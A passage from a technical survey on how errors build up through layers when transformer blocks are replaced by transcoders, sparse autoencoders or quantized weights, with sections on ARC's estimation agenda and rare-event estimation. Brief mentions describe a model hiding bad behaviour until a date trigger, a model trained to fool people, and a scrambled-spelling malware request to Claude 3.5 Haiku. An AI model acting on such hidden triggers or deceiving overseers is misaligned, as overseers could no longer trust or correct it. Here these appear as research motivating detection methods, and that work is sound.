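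The model's design explains much of this. CLIP classifies the image from the final vector of one special token, which gathers information from the patches through attention. Replacing the MLP blocks in all 12 layers left ImageNet-100 accuracy at 80.9% when done only for that token, but lowered it to 68.7% when done only for the patches. An error at a patch affects the classification only if attention later carries it to the special token, and an early error has many more chances to reach it than a late one.

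Chatzoudis and colleagues also compared three rules for choosing the active features: learned thresholds, the 128 largest positive strengths, and the 128 largest in absolute value. The results show how the error per layer relates to the whole chain's accuracy on ImageNet-100.

| Network | Rule | Variance unexplained per layer | Accuracy lost with all 12 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Thresholds | 5.0% | 1.2 points |
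| ViT-B/16 | Largest positive | 5.5% | 3.4 points |
| ViT-B/16 | Largest absolute | 9.2% | 13.6 points |
| ViT-B/32 | Largest positive | 10.1% | 11.5 points |
| ViT-B/32 | Thresholds | 10.2% | 8.8 points |
| ViT-B/32 | Largest absolute | 15.0% | 20.2 points |

Within ViT-B/16, raising the unexplained variance from 5.5% to 9.2% quadrupled the loss of accuracy. Small errors rarely change which description matches best, so a chain can tolerate them up to a point. A 12-layer chain with 5% unexplained variance per layer is still a good classifier, so full replacement doesn't have to fail.

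The cross-layer design did slightly worse here than separate transcoders when it replaced all 12 layers for all tokens, whereas it did clearly better in Anthropic's language model. The reconstructions of patch tokens drew mostly on features from the same layer, so links from earlier layers added little.

### An image generator and a chess player

Two other projects built replacements for large parts of a transformer, but used them mainly to find features and how those features connect. *DifFRACT* trained transcoders for the first 16 of the 57 blocks in the image generator FLUX.1. In its steering experiments, which strengthen or suppress chosen features, only the MLP blocks that contain those features run through their transcoders. The rest of the model runs unchanged, so few errors can accumulate.

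Lin and colleagues replaced the attention and MLP blocks in all 15 layers of Leela Chess Zero, a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Each replacement had 16,384 features, with 30 active on every square of the board. Explained variance was lowest for attention in the middle layers. To test a feature, they added or subtracted its direction in the original model's residual stream, then ran the remaining original layers. Their evidence about particular moves therefore doesn't depend on a chain of replacements, and they measured fidelity one layer at a time.

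### Making the replacement exact for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model matched the original model's top token only half of the time, so it was a poor substitute for the model they wanted to explain. They solved this by correcting the replacement separately for each prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* calls the uncorrected version a full replacement model and the corrected one a local replacement model.

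To build a local replacement model, the researchers first run the original model on the prompt and record everything. At each layer and token, they add a constant error term equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction. If T is the replacement for a block and x₀ is the block's true input on this prompt, the output for any input x is

T(x) + [MLP(x₀) − T(x₀)]

At x = x₀ this equals MLP(x₀) exactly, so no error reaches the next layer or accumulates, and the final prediction is the same as the original model's. The match holds by construction for any T, so it is not evidence that the features are right.

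The researchers also freeze the attention weights and the numbers that the normalization steps divide by, keeping both at their values from the original run. The replaced MLP blocks are then the only nonlinear parts left, so the input to any feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

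Freezing attention leaves out why one token attends to another, which is sometimes the main part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as the correct year.

### How much the error terms carry

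An error term has arrows going out but none coming in, since nothing in the graph explains how it arose. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens, with more weight on nodes that matter more for the prediction. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence on the prediction that starts at the prompt rather than at an error term. Both use absolute values, so contributions that cancel still count.

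For one prompt, whose next word is "telephone", the scores were as follows:

| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Even with the better method, error terms supplied 20% of the weighted input, and 39% of the influence on the prediction came originally from them.

The two methods have almost the same completeness but very different replacement scores. The number of steps can explain this difference. An average path from the input to the prediction had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. If a fixed share of the influence survives each step, the first method should keep 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 of it and the second 0.78^3.7 = 0.40. Both are close to the reported scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt. The cross-layer design apparently gains much more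 from having fewer steps than from smaller errors at each step.

Removing nodes to make a graph readable leaves out still more. In a second example, where everything removed from the graph counted as error, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes kept by the default setting, and 0.58 with 27 nodes.

In FLUX.1 graphs that explain image features, earlier features account for 46% of the input, error terms for 30% and the model's own inputs for 12%. Thresholds and pruning remove the rest. In graphs that explain text features, earlier features account for 84%. Better transcoders would not eliminate the error terms entirely, because these also include contributions from features left untraced for lack of time.

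### What the errors contain

In Gurnee's test on GPT-2, described earlier, the errors did more harm than random noise of the same size, so ignoring them is less safe than ignoring random noise would be. Given Lee and Heimersheim's later comparison, the errors may do more harm simply because they lie in directions that the model uses.

Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the error to concepts that their transcoder has no feature for. This makes the errors largest where an explanation would be most useful. In one test, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Text like this is rare in the training data, and an average error measured on ordinary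 text doesn't reflect how large the error is on such text.

A low error doesn't prove that the learned features are the ones the model uses, either. In the five-layer model of Korznikov and colleagues, the transcoder had exactly as many features as the block had neurons, so a perfect solution was available. The transcoder reproduced the block's output with a normalized error of 1%, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's true output vector and the closest learned one was only 0.709, or an angle of about 45 degrees. For the SAE, the average similarity was 0.465. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values but which scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on several standard tests.

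The cross-layer design can also leave out steps that the original model uses. On a prompt about capitals, separate transcoders gave a seven-step path in which features for Copenhagen activated one another. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole path with features at layer 1. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but it omits the way features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other in the longer version. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph misrepresents how it works.

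### Errors return when the activations change

An explanation should also predict what happens when someone changes the model's activations. Error terms don't help with this because they are constants. If an input moves from x₀ to x₀ + δ, the local replacement model's output changes by T(x₀ + δ) − T(x₀), while the original block's output changes by MLP(x₀ + δ) − MLP(x₀). These changes may differ even though the two models agree at x₀, and any difference passes to later layers.

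Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Two equally large effects with that similarity would have an error of 0.4, so the mismatch at this point was mostly in direction. Over further layers, the direction gradually got worse and the size became badly wrong, especially with more features. Separate transcoders started with a smaller error than the cross-layer transcoder, but their error grew slightly faster.

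The researchers suspect that the frozen normalization causes the wrong sizes. In the original model, a disturbance that enlarges the residual stream also enlarges the number that normalization divides by, which limits the disturbance's effect. The local replacement model keeps that number fixed, so the correction that makes the model exact on one prompt also removes this damping.

Predictions over short distances were more accurate. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature from the original model. But the measured effects were often weaker than the graphs indicated. The researchers often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its normal strength, instead of switching it off, to change the model's prediction noticeably, probably because the features capture only part of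 each mechanism.

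## Does training the replacements together solve the problem?

If errors accumulate because each transcoder trains on clean activations but receives altered ones in the chain, the remedy is to train all the replacements while they run together, so that each one adjusts to the errors it will receive. This is plausible because moment chains improved a lot with corrections fitted on their own drifted states.

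Replacements trained together may match the model's output by computing it differently, which is called rerouting. Suppose one layer doubles its input and the next triples it, so the two together multiply by 6. If the first replacement multiplies by only 1.8, joint training can push the second to multiply by about 3.33. The output is then correct, but neither replacement describes its own layer correctly.

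### SAEs trained on the model's output

Rerouting can happen even with a single replacement. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs for GPT-2 Small in three ways. The ordinary SAE minimizes its own reconstruction error. The end-to-end SAE instead minimizes the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions when the reconstruction replaces the original activation, plus a penalty for active features. A third version also minimizes the squared error of the activations at all later layers. Training changes only the SAE's weights, not the language model's.

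The table compares three SAEs for the residual stream halfway through the model. The researchers chose these SAEs because all three worsen the model's predictions by similar amounts.

| Training goal | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the activation | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later activations | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

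With the same number of active features, both end-to-end versions increased the loss by less than 45% of the amount the ordinary SAE did. Doubling the training data or enlarging the dictionary didn't noticeably improve the ordinary SAE. Much of what the ordinary SAE reconstructs therefore has little effect on the network's predictions.

The SAE trained only on the output gave predictions as good as the ordinary SAE's, but its errors were far larger at every later layer, so the network produced nearly the same result through different intermediate activations. Retraining this SAE from another random seed also produced quite different features, so many sets of features can give the same output.

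Adding the loss on later activations largely fixed both problems. The errors in later layers fell almost to the level of the ordinary SAE, and the features recurred across seeds. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. Researchers have since looked for other ways to include effects on the output. *Features that Make a Difference*, by Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, uses gradients because ordinary training tends to neglect features that have small activations but strongly influence the output.

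Braun and colleagues replaced the activations at only one place at a time, so their results don't show whether end-to-end training stops errors from accumulating.

### Three ways to run the same replacements

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tests this on all the MLP blocks of a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The researchers trained each set of transcoders to minimize the KL divergence of the final predictions under one of three protocols: clean-input; error-propagating, in which each transcoder also receives the errors of those before it; and single-layer, which replaces one block and leaves the other three intact. They then tested every set under all three.

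| Replacements | Rise in loss on the training protocol | Rise in loss on another protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 on clean inputs |
| Transcoders, clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with errors propagating |
| Transcoders, single-layer | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four replaced |

When the clean-input transcoders receive each other's errors, the rise in loss goes from 0.18, which multiplies perplexity by 1.2, to 2.9, which multiplies it by 18 and makes them almost useless. Transcoders trained with errors did much worse when they received the correct inputs, although a good approximation of an MLP block should become more accurate when its input does. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

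Joint training improved the output. With all four blocks replaced and errors propagating, jointly trained transcoders raised the loss by 0.32 at best, compared with at least 0.56 for transcoders trained one at a time. Some of this improvement probably comes from errors in different layers partly cancelling. Even the best single-layer transcoders, which were trained specifically to do little damage on their own, raised the loss by 0.13 each, or 0.52 for four, and a total of 0.32 would be hard to reach without some cancellation.

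The single-layer transcoders also left little accumulation to remove. Four times the damage from one block would be 0.52 to 0.76, compared with the measured 0.56 to 0.99, so in this model the errors' combined effect on the loss was little more than the sum of their separate effects. A model with dozens of layers would leave more room for errors to accumulate and for layers to compensate for one another.

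The paper argues that a faithful replacement should score about the same under all three protocols. If a transcoder computes what its MLP block computes, it should work wherever its input comes from. A large gap between protocols means the transcoder relies on a particular pattern of errors in the other layers.

The scores on clean and altered inputs have to be good as well as similar. A replacement that outputs the same vector for every input scores exactly the same on both, but it explains nothing.

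### Splitting the weights instead

The same paper proposes a method that leaves less room for rerouting, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It doesn't train a new network to imitate a block. Instead, it splits each of the model's own weight matrices into simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece, called a subcomponent, measures how far the input points along one direction, v, and adds a matching amount of another direction, u, to the output. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact.

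A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the program multiplies every subcomponent by a number between this estimate and 1. The necessary ones therefore stay, while the others can shrink or vanish in any combination. Training penalizes any resulting change in the predictions. Some combinations are random, and an algorithm searches for others that change the predictions as much as possible. Further penalties keep the number of necessary subcomponents small.

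Requiring the output to stay right when any combination of unnecessary pieces is removed rules out an extreme form of rerouting. In this form, every training text has its own invented set of weights that gives the right output for that text. This lookup table would reproduce all the outputs without reflecting how the model works. It passes a test that removes all the unnecessary pieces at once, but fails when the pieces for other texts stay in.

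The researchers split 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 subcomponents in active use, of which an average of 205 are necessary for each token. The original model has a loss of 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with every subcomponent in place and 2.94 with only the necessary ones. The original model reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute, so the sparse version leaves out much of what the model learned.

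Under the three protocols, VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42. Transcoders raised it less on the protocol they had trained on, for example by 0.23 on clean inputs with 16 active features per layer. The researchers regard this as an expected drawback of faithfulness, since a replacement that adapts to one pattern of errors should do better on that pattern.

VPD's stable scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because its training already includes situations much like the clean-input and error-propagating tests: it removes random subsets of subcomponents from random subsets of layers. The comparison would be fairer if it included a transcoder trained on a mixture of protocols.

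VPD's single-layer score is also surprisingly high. If errors in different layers have unrelated effects, replacing one block should do about a quarter of the damage of replacing four, as it roughly did for the transcoders trained one at a time. With VPD, replacing one block did at least three quarters of the damage of replacing four. This may be because VPD's errors partly offset each other when all four layers run together, which would be a mild case of the problem the test is meant to detect.

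Even with VPD, removing certain groups of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents ruins the predictions. A 20-step search for harmful groups produced a KL divergence from the original model of 0.83, and a 320-step search produced one of 40. The researchers want VPD to be more robust, but not completely robust, because an extreme search can exploit faint interference from parts of the network that play almost no role on a given text.

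They also compared runs with different random seeds by matching each direction to the closest one in a second run and averaging the cosine similarities.

| Method | Similarity across seeds |
|---|---|
| Transcoders trained to match each block's output | 0.81 |
| Transcoders trained on the final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained to match each block's output | 0.61 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final predictions | 0.35 |
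| VPD, output directions (u) | 0.48 |
| VPD, input directions (v) | 0.52 |

Training on the final predictions made the features much less repeatable, as it did for Braun and colleagues' SAEs. The ordinary transcoders in the second row were trained one layer at a time, so the instability comes from the choice of loss and doesn't require several replacements to run together. VPD is only slightly more repeatable. The researchers are unsure how much this matters, because a network may have many equally valid decompositions.

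### Errors that don't reach the output

Training on the model's output gives a better measure of which errors matter than reconstruction error does, and the two measures can differ a lot. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski's pruned MLP blocks keep only the most active neurons and apply a trained linear correction. These blocks changed the predictions of Gemma 3 4B less than transcoders did, although they left more of the variance unexplained.

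Without the correction, the pruned blocks left more than 100% of the variance unexplained, which is worse than always predicting the mean output. With the correction, the researchers added a direct linear path from the block's input and an extra term for each active neuron. These additions reduced the unexplained variance further but didn't improve the KL divergence, so the error they removed evidently had little effect on the predictions. Pruned neurons also had better KL divergence than transcoders in other Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

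The comparison favors the pruned blocks in one respect, because their correction was trained to minimize KL divergence as well as reconstruction error, whereas transcoders are usually trained on reconstruction error alone. Part of the pruned blocks' advantage could therefore come from the kind of compensation that made the jointly trained transcoders look good.

A second measurement, which doesn't have this problem, compared the Jacobian of each replacement with that of the original block to test whether the two respond alike to small changes in the input. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the block's. Pruned neurons without any trained correction matched or exceeded the transcoders' similarity across the late layers. They have an advantage here too, since they are parts of the original block, but the result can't have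 come from training with a loss on the final predictions.

Nearly all of the transcoder's similarity came from features that closely copy a single neuron. Its other features together reached a similarity of only about 0.05, so they contribute little to predicting how the block responds to a change. They may still be useful for labeling text, since transcoders had features for specific two-word phrases that single neurons almost never represented.

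### Quantization as a comparison

Quantization stores each weight in a few bits, often four instead of 16, so it approximates every layer of very deep models. Many methods work through the layers one at a time and choose rounded weights that reproduce each layer's output on a set of calibration texts. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) points out a flaw in calibrating on the original activations: once earlier layers are quantized, the layer no longer receives those activations. It also bounds the total error of a residual network with L blocks by

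ε₁(1 + K₂)(1 + K₃)…(1 + K_L) + ε₂(1 + K₃)…(1 + K_L) + … + ε_L

Here ε is the one-step error of each block, and K is the largest factor by which the quantized block can stretch a difference in its input. The bound is the error recursion with a gain of 1 + K, which is never below 1, even if the real blocks shrink errors.

In Qwen3 models, Zhou and colleagues found that the inherited error outweighs the fresh error at every stage of the network. In the middle layers, the smaller models kept enlarging the inherited error, while the larger ones mostly preserved it or shrank it slightly. The larger models also had smaller fresh errors in most layers, so they had less total error.

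Errors accumulate more in looped transformers, which pass the activations through the same layers several times. *LoopQuant* (2026) tracked the error in two such models on math problems, with weights and activations stored in four bits. With conventional quantization methods, the error accumulated markedly and spiked periodically. In one case the relative error stayed above 1.2 for several layers after the first loop, so the error was larger than the activation itself.

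Arai and Ichikawa proposed a remedy in 2025, quantization error propagation (QEP). As *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2026) explains, it corrects a layer's weights before rounding them, to reduce the effect of errors from earlier layers. If X is the layer's original input on the calibration texts and X̂ the input from the quantized layers, the corrected weights are

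W* = W + α · W(X − X̂)X̂ᵀ(X̂X̂ᵀ)⁻¹

At α = 1, this makes W*X̂ as close as possible to the original output WX. Smaller values of α correct only part of the error.

Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, worked out when the correction is sure to reduce the error at the end of the network. In a network without nonlinear functions, it never increases the mean squared error, provided that the rounding errors average zero whatever happened earlier and have the same spread with and without the correction. For two layers that each multiply by a single weight, w₁ and then w₂, the mean squared error for an input x is

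x²s²[(1 − α)²w₂² + w₁² + s²]

where s is the typical size of a rounding error. If both weights are 1 and s is small, full correction halves the squared error. What remains comes almost entirely from rounding the second weight, which no later layer can correct.

The published guarantee that QEP's correction always helps fails if the inherited error and the fresh rounding error tend to cancel. Suppose a layer should turn 5 into 10 by multiplying by 2, but earlier errors have raised its input to 5.5. If rounding lowers the weight by 0.2, to 1.8, the output is 9.9, only 0.1 too low. QEP would first correct the weight to 1.82. If rounding then lowers it by the same 0.2, the output is 8.9, and the error is 11 times as large. Guo uses this mechanism to refute the guarantee. In Henry's moment chains, correcting one statistic likewise removed errors that had been offsetting others.

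With ReLU, rounding errors can also switch neurons on or off. Even when they don't, the correction can move error from texts where a neuron is off, and the error does no harm, to texts where the neuron is on.

Correction seems to help. Guo tested two models with 8 billion parameters at four bits, and correcting at half strength beat plain rounding in every test. But choosing the strengths to lower the whole network's loss on the calibration texts didn't reliably lower its loss on new texts. Tuning all the layers together can therefore overfit a small sample.

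The comparison between quantized models and sparse replacements applies only to their output. A quantized model just has to give good answers, so one layer's weights can make up for another's errors. A sparse replacement is meant to explain the original model, so it also has to describe that model's internal steps correctly. In the example above, the corrected weight is 1.82 rather than the true 2 because it compensates for an error that the original model never made. Reading it as a description of that layer would therefore be misleading.

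### A test for rerouting

Rerouting can improve any score that training minimizes, including the score on each of the three protocols. A test should therefore measure something that training didn't use.

One way to test whether the replacements have adapted to each other's errors is to train two sets from different random seeds and combine them, taking odd layers from one set and even layers from the other. The mixed chain should do about as well as the two originals if every replacement approximates its own block, and much worse if the replacements depend on their partners' errors. But this test would not reveal any systematic error that both sets share, such as a first layer that is always too weak and a second that always makes up for it.

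Changing an activation in the middle of the network would reveal differences that ordinary inputs don't. In the two-layer example, the original and rerouted models agree on every ordinary input, but adding 1 to the value between the layers changes the original output by 3 and the rerouted output by 3.33. The strongest claims about features also need evidence from interventions. Shi and colleagues grade such claims, and for those near the top of their scale, they require intervening on the feature and measuring how behavior changes.

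VPD makes such experiments easy because a researcher can remove subcomponents from the original model itself. In one text, the model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 55%. Removing one subcomponent lowered this to 16%, removing another instead lowered it to 24%, and removing both lowered it to 5%. This confirms that both subcomponents matter for predicting the bracket, but it doesn't test the interactions between all the layers.

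To test joint training on a full chain of replacements, a researcher could make the same changes in the original model and in two replacement models, one trained layer by layer and the other jointly. Both replacement models should have the same number of active features, and the changes should be of a kind that neither training run included. The researcher would then compare the effects on every later layer and on the predictions. If joint training brings these effects closer to those in the original model, it has corrected the replacements. If it improves ordinary predictions without bringing the effects closer, it has rerouted the computation.

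## What depth implies for analysing frontier-scale models

Large language models are deep but also very wide. Under the (L/n)ᴷ conjecture for random networks, extra width offsets extra depth, so the ratio of depth to width, L/n, gives a rough first estimate of how hard a model is to analyze. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the shapes of their leading models, but developers of open-weight models do. The table takes n to be the width of the residual stream. The last column lists L²/n, which determines whether tracking third cumulants beats random sampling.

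| Model | Layers | Width | L/n | L²/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 48 | 1,600 | 1/33 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 61 | 7,168 | 1/118 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 126 | 16,384 | 1/130 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 64 | 5,120 | 1/80 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 94 | 4,096 | 1/44 | 2.2 |

All five values of L/n are well below the 1/8 used in the first phase of the estimation contest, where sampling won. Three are also below the 1/64 used in the second phase, where cumulants won. Llama 3.1 405B has 2.6 times as many layers as GPT-2 XL but is ten times as wide, so its ratio is better, at about a quarter of GPT-2 XL's.

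The comparison with sampling is closer. With the constant c ≈ 0.15 estimated from the contest, the two methods have equal squared error for the same computation when L²/n is about 0.67. In a random ReLU network shaped like DeepSeek-V3, sampling's squared error would be 1.6 times that of third cumulants. It would be half that of third cumulants with the shape of Llama 3.1 405B, and a tenth with the shape of Qwen3-235B. 504aldo's improvements gave a factor of about 30 in the second phase. If that carried over, it would make cumulants more accurate than sampling for all five shapes.

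### Why real models may be harder

These figures are for random weights, and training changes the weights. *The Weights Already Know* (Henry, 2026) describes 1,569 trained ReLU networks, with widths of 64 to 512 and depths of 8 to 64, built for comparison with random ones. When a network had learned to sort inputs into C classes, its first layer had exactly C − 1 significant dimensions, with no exceptions in 240 networks. The class centers span the same number of dimensions. A ten-class task therefore produces nine special directions in a layer that may be 256 neurons wide. The theorems on cumulant propagation assume weights with no special directions.

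Nine directions are easy to describe, so an estimator could take them into account, but a language model has to learn far more than ten classes. The directions also differ between training runs. When Henry trained networks on the same task from two random seeds, their activation directions overlapped no more than they would by chance. After he rotated one network's activations to fit the other's, the overlap in early layers rose to 0.99. An analyst therefore can't simply reuse the directions found in one network for another.

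Residual connections and normalization can shrink relative errors in a transformer, so L/n may overstate how hard it is to analyse. But attention makes the analysis harder. Moment propagation has no formula for attention's softmax. Attention also links token positions, so the analysis has to track how activations at different positions vary together. For 1,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 405B, each layer has 16 million activations, and their covariance matrix has 2.7 × 10¹⁴ entries, over 600 times the number of weights in the model.

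Real inputs are another difficulty, because the theorems assume Gaussian inputs and nobody has a formula for the requests people send to a chatbot. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes learning the input distribution from real examples and then computing the model's average behavior from its weights. The argument for using examples to learn the inputs but not the model's behavior is that training has optimized the model to look good, and possibly to fool people, whereas nothing has optimized the world's data that way.

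A single ReLU shows how this can help. Suppose its inputs are Gaussian with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 0. Estimating the ReLU's mean output by averaging its outputs on T samples gives a mean squared error of 0.341/T. Using the samples to estimate only the input mean, then applying the exact ReLU formula, reduces the error to about 0.25/T. However, this method requires an assumption about the form of the distribution, and ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

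### Following structure through training

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would revise the advice given to the estimator after each training step, to reflect any structure that training added to the weights.

The estimator would then compute the probability of a catastrophic failure, and further training would reduce that probability. The Alignment Research Center suggests defining such a failure with a "catastrophe detector", such as a group of AI models that carefully examines each output.

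Cryptography gives a reason to study the training process as well as the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, analyzing them after training would be hopeless, but an analyst who had recorded each piece of structure as it formed might not have to unscramble anything.

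The advice also has to be quick to use. *A Mike's-Eye View* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, so a very short program describes the network completely. But running that program means repeating the training. The post suggests useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the one before. It also says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

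### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows how hard trained weights can be even in tiny models. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The researchers spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read one number x at a time and update a vector h:

h(next) = ReLU(Wh + wx)

A list of ten numbers passes through ten layers that share the same weights. An explanation counts as successful if it predicts the model's accuracy from the weights at least as efficiently as sampling does.

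| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | Result of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | almost 100% | Fully understood |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less understood, about as efficient as sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Not understood |

For the smallest model, the researchers checked every region in which the network is linear and predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so they already had to use approximate symmetries for the 32-parameter model.

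In the 432-parameter model, researchers worked out roughly what five of the 16 neurons compute. One of these neurons holds approximately the largest number read so far, excluding the most recent number. Most of the other neurons have denser connections that the researchers couldn't work out. They also didn't account for the errors in their approximations, which matter more for more complicated neurons. The Alignment Research Center would consider matching sampling on this model a major breakthrough.

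Small models are not necessarily easier for these methods. An AlgZoo network with ten steps and 16 neurons has an L/n of 0.63, about 80 times the ratio for Llama 3.1 405B, so there is little of the averaging that moment propagation relies on. AlgZoo is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to explain a network completely than of how hard it is to estimate averages in wide models. But language models can easily do the same tasks, so anyone who wants to explain a language model completely should be able to explain these networks.

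### An error budget for 100 layers

An analyst who wants the approximate activations after 100 layers to be within 10% of the true ones can use the error recursion to find the largest one-step error allowed at each layer, as a share of the residual stream.

| Gain per layer | Aligned errors | Random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1.01 | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| 1.1 | 0.00007% | 0.0003% |

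An approximation can be off by up to 4.4% in the best of these cases, but its error has to be about 60,000 times smaller in the worst. So an analyst who doesn't know the gain and the alignment of the errors can't tell from single layers whether the whole chain will work.

Researchers usually report a sparse replacement's error relative to the output of one block, which is only part of the stream. Tarawneh's calculation for a growing stream covers this case. If errors have random signs and the gain for relative errors is 1, the total error after 100 blocks is 2.3 times the error per block. Each block can therefore again have an error of about 4.4%, or 0.19% when squared, for a total error of about 10%.

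Published replacements have errors well above this limit. The transcoder of Korznikov and colleagues had a squared error of 1% at one layer of a very small model, five times the limit. The best replacements for the image classifier CLIP left 5% of the variance unexplained, about 26 times the limit. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues reported a normalized error of 21.7%, which is five times the limit if it measures the error's size and over 100 times if it measures the squared error.

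A 10% limit on the final error may be stricter than necessary, however. By the same formula, a 12-layer chain with 5% unexplained variance should end with an error of almost 40%, but the CLIP chain lost only 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. Choosing the best of 100 labels is possible even with large errors, but predicting the probability of a rare output, or the effect of changing one feature, probably requires smaller ones.

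We can also judge an error by how much training it undoes. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that putting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream at a single layer made its predictions about as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Bushnaq also pointed out that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. The better a model is, the more compute it takes to lower its loss further, so the same rise in loss undoes more of a frontier model's training than of a small model's.

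### Errors over generated text

A language model generates one token at a time, using everything it has generated so far, so errors can build up along the text as well as through the layers. They spread through attention, which uses the altered activations at earlier positions, and through the text when an error changes the chosen token.

A small error often leaves the choice of token unchanged, so it doesn't show in the text. But a longer text has more positions where an error could change the token. If a replacement model picks the same token as the original 99% of the time, independently at each position, the chance that all of 1,000 tokens match is 0.004%. With 99.9% agreement it is 37%, and with 99.99% it is 90%. On the fairly hard prompts that Ameisen and colleagues used, agreement was 50%. At that rate, the chance of ten matching tokens in a row would be about one in a thousand.

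Many of these differences, such as a synonym or a different order of steps, would be harmless. When Labiosa and colleagues added typing errors to math problems, Llama 3 8B still solved most of the ones it had solved before. Those errors were in the problem rather than the answer, but the result shows that a model can often handle altered text.

The KL divergence between the original and replacement models' distributions over whole texts is exactly the sum of the average divergences at each token, measured on texts that the original model writes. A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, which makes a typical text by the original model about 22,000 times less probable under the replacement. The best jointly trained transcoders in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raised the loss by 0.32 per token. If their KL divergence per token is similar, it would add up to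 32 over 100 tokens.

An analyst who wants to explain an existing text can avoid part of the error build-up by giving the replacement model the original tokens at every step. This isn't possible when the analyst is estimating what a model might do in texts it hasn't written yet. If the model has 100 layers and writes 1,000 tokens, the estimate has to cover 100,000 layer steps, and AI agents often write many more than 1,000 tokens.

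### Choosing a method for the purpose

Depth weakens guarantees most, and the best verifiers handle only networks with millions of parameters, while frontier models have at least hundreds of billions. For now, a guarantee is more realistic for a small separate component, such as a classifier that screens requests, than for the model itself.

Rare events are a better target, since an estimate can be useful without being certain. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes tests on transformers with one, two and four layers and roughly a million parameters. Each method estimated how often a particular token, such as "tree", would be the model's top prediction. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and each method could use about 100,000 runs.

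One method ran the model on N random inputs, split each final activation vector into two parts, and recombined every first part with every second part. This gave N² artificial examples, which the method treated as valid by assuming that the two parts are independent. A sorting trick avoided computing each example separately. The method did better than plain sampling, which usually finds no cases.

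Importance sampling did better still. It draws inputs that are more likely to cause the event and weights the results to correct for this. Both methods run every layer exactly, so neither accumulates errors with depth. The recombination method approximates only at the last layer.

Hilton still expects methods that look inside the model to be necessary in the worst case. Suppose a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write convincing news articles from 2032, in which case importance sampling would not find the bad behavior. An analysis of the model might instead reveal three neurons that each detect one detail and together trigger the behavior. If each fires independently in one case in a million, all three fire in one case in 10¹⁸. That is too rare to measure by sampling whole runs, but a million or so runs per neuron would be enough for a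 rough estimate.

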